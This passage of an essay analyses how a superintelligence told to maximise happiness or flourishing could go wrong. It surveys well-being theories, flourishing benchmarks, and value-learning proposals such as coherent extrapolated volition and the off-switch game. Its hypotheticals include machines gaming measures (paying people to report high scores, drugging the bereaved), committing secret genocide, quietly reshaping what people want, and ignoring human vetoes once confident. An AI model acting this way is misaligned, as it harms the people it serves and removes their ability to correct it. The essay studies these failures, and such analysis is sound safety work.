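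People also seem to care about the order of good and bad periods. If the four quarters of one life rate 2, 4, 6 and 8, and those of another rate 8, 6, 4 and 2, both add up to 20, but most people would probably choose the life that improves. The philosophers Michael Slote and David Velleman have both argued that a happy ending counts for more than a happy middle. But a machine instructed only to make lives improve over time could do so most reliably by making childhood miserable.

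Some of this preference may come from errors of memory. Researchers asked patients to rate their pain during a colonoscopy, which was then often done without sedation, and to rate the whole procedure afterwards. The later ratings depended mostly on the pain at the worst moment and at the end, and the length of the procedure had no effect on them. Suppose the pain in successive minutes is 2, 5, 8 and 7, and that memory averages the peak and the end. The patient remembers a pain of 7.5. If the doctor adds three more minutes at level 3, the total pain rises from 22 to 31, but the remembered pain falls to 5.5. Ed Diener and colleagues found the same pattern in people's judgments of entire lives. A machine that maximised such judgments might make everyone's last week very happy and leave the rest of their lives mediocre.

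Memory probably doesn't fully explain why the order of experiences matters. Someone whose early failures taught her what she needed to succeed later may reasonably think that the success changed the significance of those failures. In that case, the order matters because of how the parts of her life are connected, and a machine that only sorted her experiences from worst to best would not account for those connections.

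### Is the hedonic and eudaimonic division a good one?

The psychologists Todd Kashdan, Robert Biswas-Diener and Laura King argued in 2008 that their field should stop dividing happiness into hedonic and eudaimonic kinds. They complained that researchers had defined eudaimonia in too many ways for the results to be combined, and that the measures of the two kinds overlapped heavily. They also thought the division misused Aristotle, who was evaluating lives, not collecting reports of feelings, and that it encouraged psychologists to rank one kind of happiness as morally superior. They recommended studying specific components of happiness and how these affect one another.

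Waterman, who had spent years measuring eudaimonia, replied that two things can be strongly correlated and still be distinct. People nearly always enjoy doing things that express who they are, but they also enjoy many things that don't. Ryan and Huta answered that eudaimonia is about how people live and function, which a measure of how good they feel cannot replace.

The critics seem right about the labels. Life satisfaction is usually classed as hedonic, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is mainly not a matter of feeling, since a suffering artist can wholeheartedly affirm her life. Some theories combine hedonic and eudaimonic elements. In *Happiness, the self and human flourishing*, Haybron (2008) treats authentic happiness, an emotional state in his view, as part of fulfilling one's nature. But the replies are right that the things under the labels differ, and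 anyone writing a specification would have to address each component separately, as the critics advise.

| Component | What it adds | What goes wrong without it | What a machine might produce if it pursued only this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt pleasure | Experiences that feel good | Life is flat or painful, however admirable | Minds that feel bliss and do nothing |
| Enjoyment as an attitude | Being glad about things | People have good things and take no delight in them | Ecstasy about trivial facts |
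| Emotional condition | A good mood that lasts and shapes responses | Pleasures pass through a person who stays anxious or depressed | Serenity in a burning house |
| Life satisfaction | The person's own verdict on her life | Pleasant days add up to a life she rejects | Very low standards |
| Getting what one wants | A fit between the world and the person's aims | Others decide what is good for her | Easy desires, or false beliefs that they have come true |
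| Capacities and virtue | Activity that uses a person's abilities well | Contented passivity | Endless drills, and dangers that call for courage |
| Meaning | Engagement in something worthwhile | Comfort without any point | Grand importance attached to pebbles, or problems left unsolved |
| Autonomy | Acting willingly and by one's own standards | A well-run life that belongs to someone else | People altered to endorse their orders |
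| Competence and accomplishment | Being able to do things and achieving them | Helplessness | Games that nobody can lose |
| Relationships | Love, friendship and trust | Loneliness amid success | Affectionate families that decide everything |
| Personal growth | Development over time | Stagnation | Repeated forgetting and relearning |
| Self-acceptance | Being at ease with oneself | Achievement alongside self-contempt | People incapable of shame |
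| Engagement | Absorption in an activity | Boredom and distraction | A slot machine for everyone |
| Duration | More time for everything else | Excellent lives that end too soon | Bare consciousness for as long as possible |
| Variety | Differences between experiences | One good day for ever | Constant novelty and no lasting friends |
| Order | Improvement, and later events that redeem earlier ones | A long decline from a good start | Miserable childhoods |

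## The view that a complete enough list would work

Every disaster in that table comes from pursuing one component of happiness and ignoring the others, so the obvious remedy is to make the machine pursue all of them. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, apply this remedy to four well-known scenarios. Two are Bostrom's frozen smiles and his electrodes. In the other two, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a machine told to make all people happy either lobotomises everyone or kills them all so that nobody is left to be unhappy.

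Aliman and Kester suggest replacing happiness with well-being as psychologists measure it, for example with Seligman's five PERMA elements. They find it implausible that the smiles, the electrodes or the lobotomies would pass such a test. A lobotomised man might be cheerful, but he would probably not be absorbed in his work or close to his children. The list only has to contain one thing that the lobotomy destroys to rule it out, so even an incomplete list may exclude a great many bad outcomes.

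They then show that a good list is not enough. A machine with the goal "make all people flourish" could meet it by killing everyone, since logicians count any statement about all the members of an empty group as true. It could also carry out a secret genocide until the few people left in later generations, who know nothing about it, all flourish. Killing everyone meets the goal only because of the word "all". A machine that added up people's flourishing would score an empty world at zero and would normally score a populated one higher. The secret genocide is harder to dismiss, because the survivors would have every component on the list. That world is bad because of what happened to everybody else, which is not part of any description of the survivors' lives.

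### Two proposals from 2026

In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues argue that AI developers should aim at human flourishing as well as preventing harm. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare the present focus on harm to twentieth-century psychology, in which researchers learned a lot about mental illness but could not tell from that what a good life is. A chatbot can likewise obey every safety rule and still flatter its users or waste their time.

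They add perfectionist theories of the good life to the hedonist, desire and objective list theories. Perfectionist theories say that people live well by exercising their human capacities excellently. They would combine all four kinds of theory because the goods these theories describe support one another. For example, courage might help a woman leave a dull job for one she believes in, which would give her something worthwhile to do, satisfy an old desire and make her happier. They also warn that a single proxy such as happiness or productivity could distort people's lives, since good lives may include struggle, moral conflict and even suffering.

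A superintelligence could produce one of these goods without the others, which is a better reason for listing them all than the fact that they support one another in ordinary lives. If they always came together, a machine could pursue any one of them and the rest would follow.

Laukkonen and colleagues don't offer a finished list. They think people often misjudge what will make them better off and cultures revise their values, so they want individuals and communities to choose their own conceptions of flourishing. They support a fuller target, but they would presumably object to a superintelligence that imposed one version of it on everyone.

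Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, are more specific. Their six dimensions are physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. For each they suggest survey questions and outside indicators. Physical well-being, for example, includes how well people say they sleep, but also healthy life expectancy and injuries at work. Planetary well-being includes forest health and biodiversity, so a machine with this target could not clear the last forests merely because people wouldn't mind. The basic formula is a weighted sum:

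F = w₁ × physical + w₂ × emotional + w₃ × financial + w₄ × relational + w₅ × spiritual + w₆ × planetary

The six weights add up to 1. A separate set of weights determines how much each person's flourishing counts, so that a society can favour those who are worst off. Dividing the change in F by the resources spent gives the "Return on Flourishing". If one programme raises F by 3 points for £1 million and another raises it by 4 points for £2 million, the cheaper programme has the higher return, although it does less good. A machine that maximised the ratio might therefore choose tiny improvements that cost almost nothing.

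Ruan and colleagues also suggest an objective for AI systems that is a weighted sum of flourishing and profit or output, with the weight shifting towards flourishing as AI makes goods abundant. As long as profit has any weight, a large enough gain in profit can outweigh a loss of flourishing. If both weights are 0.5, a gain of 20 in profit and a loss of 10 in flourishing raise the score by 5. They know that totals can hide losses, and they propose rules against this. They also say that nobody has calibrated the weights or run a field trial, and that their framework is currently a way for people to judge how AI affects them, not a ready-made goal for an AI.

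### Scoring chatbots on flourishing

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) tests language models against a similar list. Its benchmark has 1,229 questions on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three-quarters of the questions have a correct answer, such as which prayer is the most important in Judaism. The rest ask for advice, such as how to tell whether one is becoming too isolated.

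Other language models, acting as experts, score the advice by answering 25 yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it would deepen the user's sense of purpose. Advice that promotes harm loses 100 points, which is more than it could earn for all its strengths. The judges also score advice on any other dimension it touches on, so an answer about retirement savings can earn points under relationships if it suggests talking to one's family.

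The researchers combine the scores with geometric means. The geometric mean of seven numbers is the seventh root of their product, so a zero on any dimension makes the overall score zero. They chose this method to stop strength in one dimension from hiding weakness in another. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 28 models, with 72 out of 100. The target was 90, which the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. o3 scored 88 on finances and only 43 on faith. The ordinary average of its seven scores is about 73, so this unevenness lowered its overall score by less than two points. The geometric mean penalizes a low score severely only when that score is near zero. If o3 had scored 10 on faith, its overall score would have been 58, compared with an ordinary average of 69.

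Gloo, the technology company that directed this research, has since tested newer models. According to Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), the best of 36 models scored 83 or 84 in June 2026. The average faith score was 80, compared with 35 in the 2025 paper, a jump so large that it probably reflects changes in the test as well as in the models. The test is also not very consistent. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the character questions fell from 83 to 37 per cent between December and June, even though Gloo kept the model's settings the same. The judges also began to treat more answers as relevant to faith and meaning, and Gloo doesn't know why.

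When the judges applied Christian norms, the same 36 models averaged 50 on faith instead of 80. People can evidently agree on a list's headings and still disagree about what counts as doing well under each one. They may also disagree about the headings. The benchmark extends a list by Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and regards religious community as a route to flourishing, not a part of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because active churchgoers tend to do better in other areas of life, but that fits VanderWeele's view at least as well as theirs.

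A high score shows that a model can give good advice in a single reply, but not that anyone is better off for receiving it. Hilliard and colleagues say that finding this out would mean following people over time. A model might tell a lonely man to phone his brother, and he might spend the evening chatting to the model instead. ImpactBench, a set of tests from researchers at MIT and other universities, comes somewhat closer by using six-turn conversations. All 14 systems it covers scored higher on avoiding harm than on actively helping, by between 4 and 22 percentage points. But another model simulates the users, and neither test gives the systems any power over people's lives.

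### A specification in five clauses

Suppose the makers of a superintelligence have read all this and write the following specification.

1. The machine shall serve all human beings.
2. It shall score each person from 0 to 10 on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, using the best measures available.
3. A person's flourishing is the average of her five scores.
4. Humanity's flourishing is the average of everyone's flourishing.
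5. The machine shall make humanity's flourishing as high as it can by lawful means.

This instruction is much better than "make us happy", and a charity that adopted it would probably do a lot of good, but a superintelligence could carry out any of its clauses in a way that causes harm.

It is unclear whether "all human beings" in the opening clause includes people not yet born. If it covers only those alive today, the machine has no reason to leave fertile soil or clean water for later generations, except to the extent that people today care about doing so. If it covers everyone who will ever live, most of the people the machine serves don't exist yet, and its actions will help determine who they are. It could arrange for only people with cheerful temperaments to be born. Laukkonen and colleagues, like Singer and de Lazari-Radek, would also count animals. The clause as written leaves them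 out, so the machine could keep billions of hens in misery to make people's breakfasts slightly more enjoyable.

The clause on scoring leaves open how to measure each component. If the machine relies on surveys, it could pay people to answer 10. Records of behaviour are harder to fake, but they allow other shortcuts. Ruan and colleagues suggest divorce rates as one indicator of how relationships are faring, but a machine could lower them by making divorce impossible. They also warn that some records, such as sickness absence, are ambiguous. A fall in absence might mean that workers are healthier or that they are afraid of losing their jobs. Using many measures helps, because a trick that improves one will often worsen another. Couples who can't divorce, for example, may say in surveys that they are miserable. This should stop crude tricks, but a superintelligence would look for tricks that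 satisfy all the measures at once.

Averaging the five components lets a gain in one offset a loss in another. Someone who scores 0 on relationships and 10 on everything else averages 8, the same as someone who scores 8 on all five. If friendships take a long time to grow, the machine might give everybody thrilling work and no friends. A geometric mean would give the first person a 0 overall. But it would also give a 0 to a contented hermit, however well the rest of his life was going, so the machine would have a strong reason to force company on him.

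Equal weights still favor the items whose scores are easiest to raise. If a 10 for accomplishment means winning a Nobel Prize, while a 10 for relationships means having three good friends, the machine can raise the relationships score much more easily and will concentrate on that. The makers would have made accomplishment matter less through their choice of scales.

The clause on humanity's flourishing has the largest consequences, because a superintelligence could affect how many people there are. The table compares four possible worlds under three rules for combining individual scores.

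| World | Total | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion people at 8 and 1 billion at 3 | 75 billion | 7.5 | 3 |
| 10 billion people at 5 | 50 billion | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 billion people at 0.1 | 1,000 billion | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 million people at 10 | 10 million | 10 | 10 |

A machine that maximised the total would choose 10,000 billion people whose lives are barely worth living. Derek Parfit used the name "the Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that such a world would be better. A machine that followed our clause and maximised the average would choose the million, and might get there by secret genocide. A machine that put the worst-off person first would also choose the million. If the population had to stay at 10 billion, a machine that maximised either the total or the average would choose the unequal world, and only one that maximised the lowest score would choose the equal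 one.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly compares welfare functions that economists use. It concludes that they would lead a powerful AI to vastly different outcomes if the AI could freely redistribute consumption and control population size. Governments can do little of either, which may be why the choice between these functions has seemed to matter little in practice.

The clause also doesn't cover time or risk. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a different target, people's power to achieve whatever goals they may have, and its objective has to combine scores across each person's goals, people, moments in time and possible futures. A machine told to promote flourishing also needs rules for combining scores across people, times and possible futures. Without them, it can't determine whether to accept a miserable century in exchange for a thousand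 good ones, or whether to risk a good future for a small chance of a perfect one.

The last clause permits any lawful means. But the law does not forbid things that nobody has ever been able to do, and a superintelligence might persuade a parliament to change the law. "As high as it can" turns the original request for an increase into an order to maximise.

### Minimum levels

Defenders of a list can repair many of these faults. Ruan and colleagues would normally approve an AI project only if it met five conditions:

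- Flourishing rises overall, compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- No important dimension falls below an agreed minimum.
- No group that the project seriously affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds under different weights, measures and time spans.
- The project does at least as well as any feasible alternative.

They imagine a company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but the workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. Under these rules the company would have to redesign the project, perhaps by guaranteeing retraining and sharing the gains, even though it might count as a success in an ordinary business review.

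If our specification required at least 6 out of 10 on every component, the machine could no longer give anyone thrilling work and no friends. It would still prefer scores of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 6, which average 9.2, to a 9 on everything. But someone with a 6 for relationships presumably has reasonable friendships, so the loss is tolerable. People may also find it easier to agree on a minimum level of friendship than on how much friendship an achievement is worth. If the measures are accurate, minimum levels would prevent most of the outcomes in the table of components, and I think they are the best reply that defenders of a list have.

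Minimum levels alone would not prevent the secret genocide, because the dead have no scores. The makers could count death as a zero and apply the minimum to everyone now alive, but then the machine would break the rule whenever somebody died of old age. If they exempted deaths that the machine didn't cause, they would have to define what counts as causing a death. For example, a machine that closes a small hospital to open two better ones may save many lives, but a man who lived next to the old one may die on the way to a new one.

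Strict minimums also fail to allow for risk and ordinary sorrow. If a vaccine had a one-in-a-million chance of killing each person who took it, giving it to 8 billion people would kill about 8,000. A rule that nobody may fall below the minimum would forbid the vaccine even if it saved millions, so the makers would have to decide how much risk to allow. A woman whose husband has just died will probably score below 6 on positive emotion for months. The machine could obey the rule by drugging her or hiding his death.

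### Consent

Defenders can deal with the drug by forbidding the machine to change people without their consent. This ban would also stop the electrodes, lobotomies and paralysed faces, even if every measure of flourishing were wrong. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", where people authorise a system to help them live by their own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", where somebody else sets the goals. A man who asks the machine to keep him off drink has consented to guidance. If he later orders whisky, the machine has to decide which of his wishes counts, and Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when a system may resist what a person says he wants.

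The ban also has to define "changing people". Learning to read permanently changes the brain of a child too young to consent, and a persuasive friend can change an adult's mind for life. A ban on every kind of influence would leave the machine hardly able to speak to anyone, but a ban on only drugs and surgery would still let it manipulate people with words, as Loosemore's reader feared. Defenders could fairly reply that the law already handles such boundaries in medicine and fraud, with parents and courts settling the hard cases. But courts can usually understand what a doctor or a salesman has done, and they may not be able to understand what a superintelligence has done.

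People who don't exist yet are a bigger problem for the ban. The machine could leave every living person unchanged and still make the next generation easy to please, by selecting embryos or redesigning schools. Selecting an embryo for its cheerful temperament doesn't change that embryo. The makers can't simply forbid the machine to shape the young, because every way of raising children shapes what they will enjoy.

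*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a machine that would increase people's power to pursue a wide variety of possible goals, with a penalty for inequality and risk, instead of working from a list of the parts of a good life. The machine would maximise this measure "softly", favouring better actions without always choosing the best one. Heitzig and Potham cautiously suggest that this might be safer than maximising utility directly. It would give people more chance to refuse the electrodes, but a lonely man could have every option open to him and remain lonely. The makers would still have to decide whose power counts and how to add it up.

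### Judging how the world gets there

Aliman and Kester trace the failures to scoring only the final outcome, as if the people who write the goal were distant observers. Under their alternative, "augmented utilitarianism", people today would judge the whole sequence, including the initial state of the world, the machine's actions and the result. Virtual reality could help them experience possible futures instead of guessing how they would feel. The secret genocide would score very badly because the judges would see the killing. Hibbard's revised formula also relies on people as they are now, but Aliman and Kester also have them judge how the outcome is reached.

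They believe this also avoids a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy a set of reasonable-sounding conditions. They say the theorem doesn't apply to rankings that depend on the mental states of the people doing the ranking. As a result, different people may rank the same worlds differently. Ten billion very happy people would probably hate to become 10,000 billion people with barely tolerable lives, but the 10,000 billion might be just as appalled by a plan to become ten billion, since nearly all of them would have to die out. The instruction would still have to specify whose reactions to use.

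Aliman and Kester concede that nobody could judge every possible future, so any goal written this way would be an approximation. They expect society to keep revising it as people learn more, including the list of what counts as well-being. That is a sensible response to ignorance, but it means nobody can expect to complete the list before switching the machine on. The machine would have to treat its list as provisional and keep learning from people how to correct it.

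## The view that the machine should learn what people value

Many of the writers who most fear the instruction would have the machine work out from evidence what people value and then act on what it learned, rather than give it a definition of happiness, even a long one. This approach is known as value learning. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Helm all favour some version of it, and Hibbard eventually did too.

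### Why not write a definition

Muehlhauser and Helm think people don't know their own values well enough to write them down. They describe a patient whose brain hemispheres could not communicate. When researchers showed the command "walk" only to his right hemisphere, he got up and walked. His left hemisphere, which had not seen the command, produced the explanation that he wanted a drink from the fridge. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that people infer their own desires much as they infer other people's, and are often wrong. Moral judgments also vary with things nobody would include in a definition of their values, such as whether there is fresh bread in the room.

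Most people know more about their reasons than that patient did, but the argument requires only that they couldn't write down everything they care about, which is surely true.

Hibbard compares values with languages. Translation programs built on linguists' rules did badly because there were too many special cases, and programs that learned from large samples of real usage did better. He expects the same of values. But unlike a translation, which a bilingual speaker can check, a machine's idea of happiness has no agreed standard to be checked against.

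A definition would also make the machine keep whatever mistakes people were making when they wrote it. A definition written by a government in 1800 might have left out the happiness of slaves. A machine that kept learning what people value could improve as they did.

### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the choice Fred would make without the mistake his "volition".

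The machine would extrapolate everyone's volition in this way and act on what the results had in common. It would ask what people would want under several conditions:

1. They knew more. Fred would ask for box B.
2. They thought faster. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes would see a simpler way.
3. They were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred plans to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The machine would leave the murder out of his volition.
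4. They had grown up further together. The machine would include the ways people influence one another, and not imagine each person deciding alone in a padded cell.

The machine would then look for agreement, considering how strong and clear each preference was as well as how many people held it. A strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. People's own wishes would also determine how the machine extrapolated their preferences.

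Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust the extrapolation. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's volition is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person today. All three should reduce the machine's trust in a "yes" more than in a "no". For example, if people's distant future selves valued cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today could understand, the machine should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the extrapolation were too chaotic, the machine should shut down safely instead of guessing.

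Muehlhauser and Helm place this proposal in a family of "ideal preference" theories, on which what is good for people is what they would want under better conditions. A person's desires can conflict, as in their example of Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't. Extrapolating what people would want under better conditions could resolve such conflicts within a person and perhaps some between people. If two believers in different gods both learned that neither god existed, they would have less to disagree about. But Muehlhauser and Helm don't know which method of extrapolation is right, whose values it should include, or how far those values would converge.

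On this view, the machine would try to work out whether people who fully understood the dopamine drip would want it, rather than whether the drip counts as happiness. Learning where the diamond is leaves Fred's aim unchanged, but fully understanding the drip could change what people want. If that understanding includes knowing how the drip feels, the machine has to consider people who have been on it, and they may want nothing else. If it doesn't, the machine leaves out what a hedonist considers the most important fact. Yudkowsky's caution about distance would count against the drip, but that caution is also a judgment about which changes of mind to trust.

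### A machine that is unsure what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, by which he means how people would rank whole futures, not just what they would buy. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats human behaviour as its main evidence, so it has a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off.

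Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues worked this out in 2017 in a model called the off-switch game. Suppose the machine has a plan to rehouse a town and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the residents will gain 10 units of what they value, and a 40 per cent chance that they will lose 12. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or wait and let the residents decide. If the residents know which case is the true one, the expected values are:

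- Going ahead: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2
- Switching off: 0
- Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine does best by waiting, because the residents will veto the plan exactly when it would hurt them. In general, if U is the unknown value of the plan and people always judge it correctly, waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than E[U], the expected value of going ahead without waiting, or 0, the value of dropping the plan.

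But the residents may choose wrongly. If they do so 30 per cent of the time in either case, waiting is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4.8, or 2.76, which is still better than going ahead. If they choose wrongly half the time, waiting is worth only 0.6, and the machine would do better to ignore them. It would also have less reason to wait as it learned more. Once it was 99 per cent sure of the gain, going ahead would be worth 9.78, while waiting for residents who were wrong 30 per cent of the time would be worth about 6.9. Russell's machine therefore defers to people only while it thinks they know something it doesn't. That is dangerous if the machine has become confident in a mistake about their preferences, though reassuring if it has learned them correctly.

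### A machine that reasons about its own goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks a superintelligence might arrive at good goals partly by itself. He begins with the problem that even an order to make paperclips doesn't settle what counts as a paperclip. It doesn't say whether a clip could be 20 nanometres long, or whether a clip would count if it could never hold paper because all the paper had been made into clips. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to work out for itself what its goal is.

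Petersen argues that a machine could learn its final goal by looking for coherence, meaning the reading of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. This is a reply to the objection that learning a final goal seems impossible, because if the machine checks its goal against some further aim, that aim must have been its real goal all along. People seem to learn final goals by looking for coherence. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we think his values have changed and also improved.

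A coherent machine has to treat its future versions as continuing the same project. Since software can copy and rewrite itself, there may be no sharp difference between a future version and a separate successor. Petersen argues that the project also extends back to the people who built the machine, so their aims help determine its goal. The same holds for the people who shaped them, and eventually for everybody. A machine told to increase happiness would therefore try to work out why people wanted that, and would presumably find that they didn't want to live in jars.

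The step from successors back to predecessors is doubtful. A machine has reason to care what its successors do because they will either achieve its aims or fail to, but it has no similar reason to serve its predecessors. A woman who inherits her father's bookshop may plan carefully for whoever takes over from her and still turn it into a café. Petersen could answer that she already knows what she wants, while the machine doesn't and has to find out from somewhere. But the machine might settle on whichever reading of its goal was easiest to carry out. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly.

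### A machine that loves people

In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing proposes instructing the machine to love humanity. He means the love found between close friends and relatives, together with compassion for people in distress. According to research he cites, people find it contradictory to say that someone loves a person but isn't invested in her well-being for her own sake. Someone who loves in this sense doesn't grant every wish. If Bea wants a house by the sea but Abe, who loves her, thinks it would be bad for her, he won't simply give her one. Because the machine would love everyone equally, it would not hurt Bea to please someone who hated her.

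Prinzing prefers a loving machine to extrapolated volition, which he thinks would take an unimaginable amount of computing for eight billion people. He also doubts that they would agree on much. Hermits and hedge fund managers might both want food and shelter but disagree about the economy. A loving machine could let them live in different places instead of waiting for them to agree. It could also learn from real examples of love, whereas nobody has ever seen an extrapolated volition. Bostrom responds to the computing problem by suggesting that the machine could start from sensible guesses, such as that people would prefer rich, happy lives to sitting on stools in a dark room in pain. Prinzing thinks the stakes require much more precision.

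Prinzing's own proposal needs a precise account of well-being. He mentions a religious zealot who sincerely believes she benefits people by forcibly converting them, but he expects a superintelligence to have better-informed views. He argues that people mostly agree on what is good for someone, even when they disagree about why. That seems right about ordinary lives, but the reasons would matter once a superintelligence could supply one good without the others. A machine that loved people and was a hedonist might put them all on the drip for their own sake. Prinzing would object that autonomy is part of well-being, but autonomy is one of the items on the lists that value learning was supposed to replace.

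### What each kind of evidence can detect

All these machines would have to learn about happiness from what they can observe. Suppose one is studying a mountaineer. She chooses to spend her savings and holidays on climbing. On the mountain, she reports being cold, frightened and bored. A month later, she calls the trip one of the best things she has ever done. Her heart rate was high throughout the climb, which fits terror and joy equally well.

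| Evidence | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | What she pursues, and what she will give up for it | How it feels, whether she chose by mistake, and options she never had |
| Reports in the moment | Pleasure, pain, mood and absorption | Satisfaction with her life as a whole, and how later events change the meaning of earlier ones |
| Later judgments | Satisfaction, achievement, a sense of meaning | How long things lasted, and feelings she has forgotten |
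| Bodily signals | Stress, arousal and some signs of pleasure, even in infants who can't speak | What a feeling is about, and whether she thinks it worthwhile |

None of this evidence directly shows whether her climbing partners really like her, so all four sources could suggest that she was happy even if her friendships were false. On a eudaimonic conception of happiness, the machine would also have to study her friends.

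Signals from the brain need interpreting, just as people's statements do, even though they may look more objective. Muehlhauser and Helm report that neuroscientists have found neurons in primates whose firing rates reflect how much value the animal expects from an action. But the brain usually seems to encode value relative to a changing reference point, which can depend on where a person is looking or whether she thinks she owns something. A machine that read these signals might rate a mug as more valuable just because someone had handed it to the person whose brain it was reading.

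### When the sources disagree about pain

In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published in 1993, 32 volunteers each held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C. The extra half-minute still hurt, though for most of them it hurt less. When the researchers let them choose which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one, even though it involved more pain overall.

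Suppose the pain is 8 on some scale for each of the first 60 seconds of both trials, and 6 for each of the long trial's last 30. The short trial then contains 480 units of pain and the long one 660. If memory averages the worst moment and the end, as it seemed to do for the colonoscopy patients described earlier, the volunteer remembers the short trial as an 8 and the long one as a 7. The volunteer later judges the long trial better and chooses it, even though the pain reported in the moment adds up to more.

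Kahneman regarded the choice as a mistake, since the long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus more. This is persuasive, because someone offered either 60 seconds of pain or the same 60 seconds followed by another 30 would presumably take the first. The machine could treat that preference as what the volunteers would want if they knew more.

Remembered pain still has consequences. In a trial published in 2003, Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman randomly assigned about half of 682 colonoscopy patients to a slightly longer procedure with a milder end. Those patients rated the whole experience 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, compared with 4.9 for the others, and were somewhat more likely to come back for another colonoscopy. A few extra minutes of discomfort may therefore have helped some of them avoid cancer.

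A machine that learned only from reports in the moment would never add those minutes, while one that learned only from later judgments might add them to every unpleasant experience. More data of either kind would not settle which is right. The makers would have to tell the machine how much felt pain matters compared with a tolerable memory, or give it some way of deciding.

### Telling wants from mistakes

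Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this difficulty. They separate what a person wants from how she plans, including all her errors. Her behaviour results from the two together, and many different pairs produce exactly the same behaviour. A volunteer who picks the longer trial might fit any of these descriptions:

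- She wants as little pain as possible, and her memory misleads her.
- She wants experiences to end well, and she chooses perfectly.
- She wants the shorter trial, and she always chooses the opposite of what she wants.

The third description is absurd, but her choices don't rule it out, and they wouldn't even if she behaved that way all her life. A machine therefore can't solve the problem by watching her in more situations.

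Scientists usually choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this isn't enough for working out what people value from their behavior, because a reasonable preference for simplicity can't separate the true description from others that would lead the machine to act very badly. Roughly, real human errors take a long time to describe, while "she always chooses perfectly" is short. A machine that chose the shorter description would conclude that gamblers who lose their savings wanted to lose them.

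The machine therefore needs assumptions about what counts as an error, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. It can't learn these from observation alone, however much it observes. People make such assumptions all the time. When a man drops his keys down a drain and swears, onlookers assume he didn't want to drop them. Asking him would help the machine only if it already assumed that what people say indicates what they want.

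A suggestion by Muehlhauser and Helm could serve as one of these assumptions. The brain seems to have one system that plans by picturing the results of actions and another that repeats whatever worked before. The machine could treat the planning system as the better guide to what a person wants, and predict when habit will override it. This would work for a smoker who lights up without thinking, but perhaps not for a man who has carefully planned a revenge he will regret. An older method, which treats inconsistent choices as random deviations from a person's true preferences, would do badly with the cold-water experiment, because the volunteers mostly erred in the same direction.

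Value learning could still work despite this result. A few simple assumptions might be enough, and people agree about many errors. But the machine's makers still have to decide some things about happiness themselves. In the pain experiment, for example, whether the volunteers were mistaken depends partly on whether happiness is how life feels or how people judge it.

### Making people easier to satisfy

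Like the desire-satisfying machines described earlier, a machine that learns what people value could succeed by changing what they want. Suppose people want wild forests and the machine can satisfy this wish only to 6 out of 10. If it persuades them to prefer simulated forests, it can reach 9. A machine that aimed to satisfy whatever preferences people ended up with would persuade them, perhaps so gently that nobody noticed. Uncertainty about what people want might encourage this, because the machine could reduce it by making them all want the same thing. Russell has suggested that social media programs designed to attract clicks may already make their users more predictable, though it is hard to tell whether users are changing or just finding what they already liked.

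Hibbard's remedy, described earlier, is to have people as they are now judge possible futures, so that changing them later can't raise the score. He also has the machine count only the people alive when it starts, so creating new people who are easily pleased doesn't raise the score either. Anyone who dies counts as a zero. Suppose three people rate a future 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for an average of 0.7. If the machine killed the third person and left her out, the average would rise to 0.9, but counting her as a zero lowers it to 0.6.

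Hibbard would build the machine in two stages, because learning human values takes a powerful AI, and a powerful AI isn't safe until it has learned them. The first system would only watch people and build a model of them. A second system would then use that model to choose actions. Hibbard admits that this design would be very intrusive.

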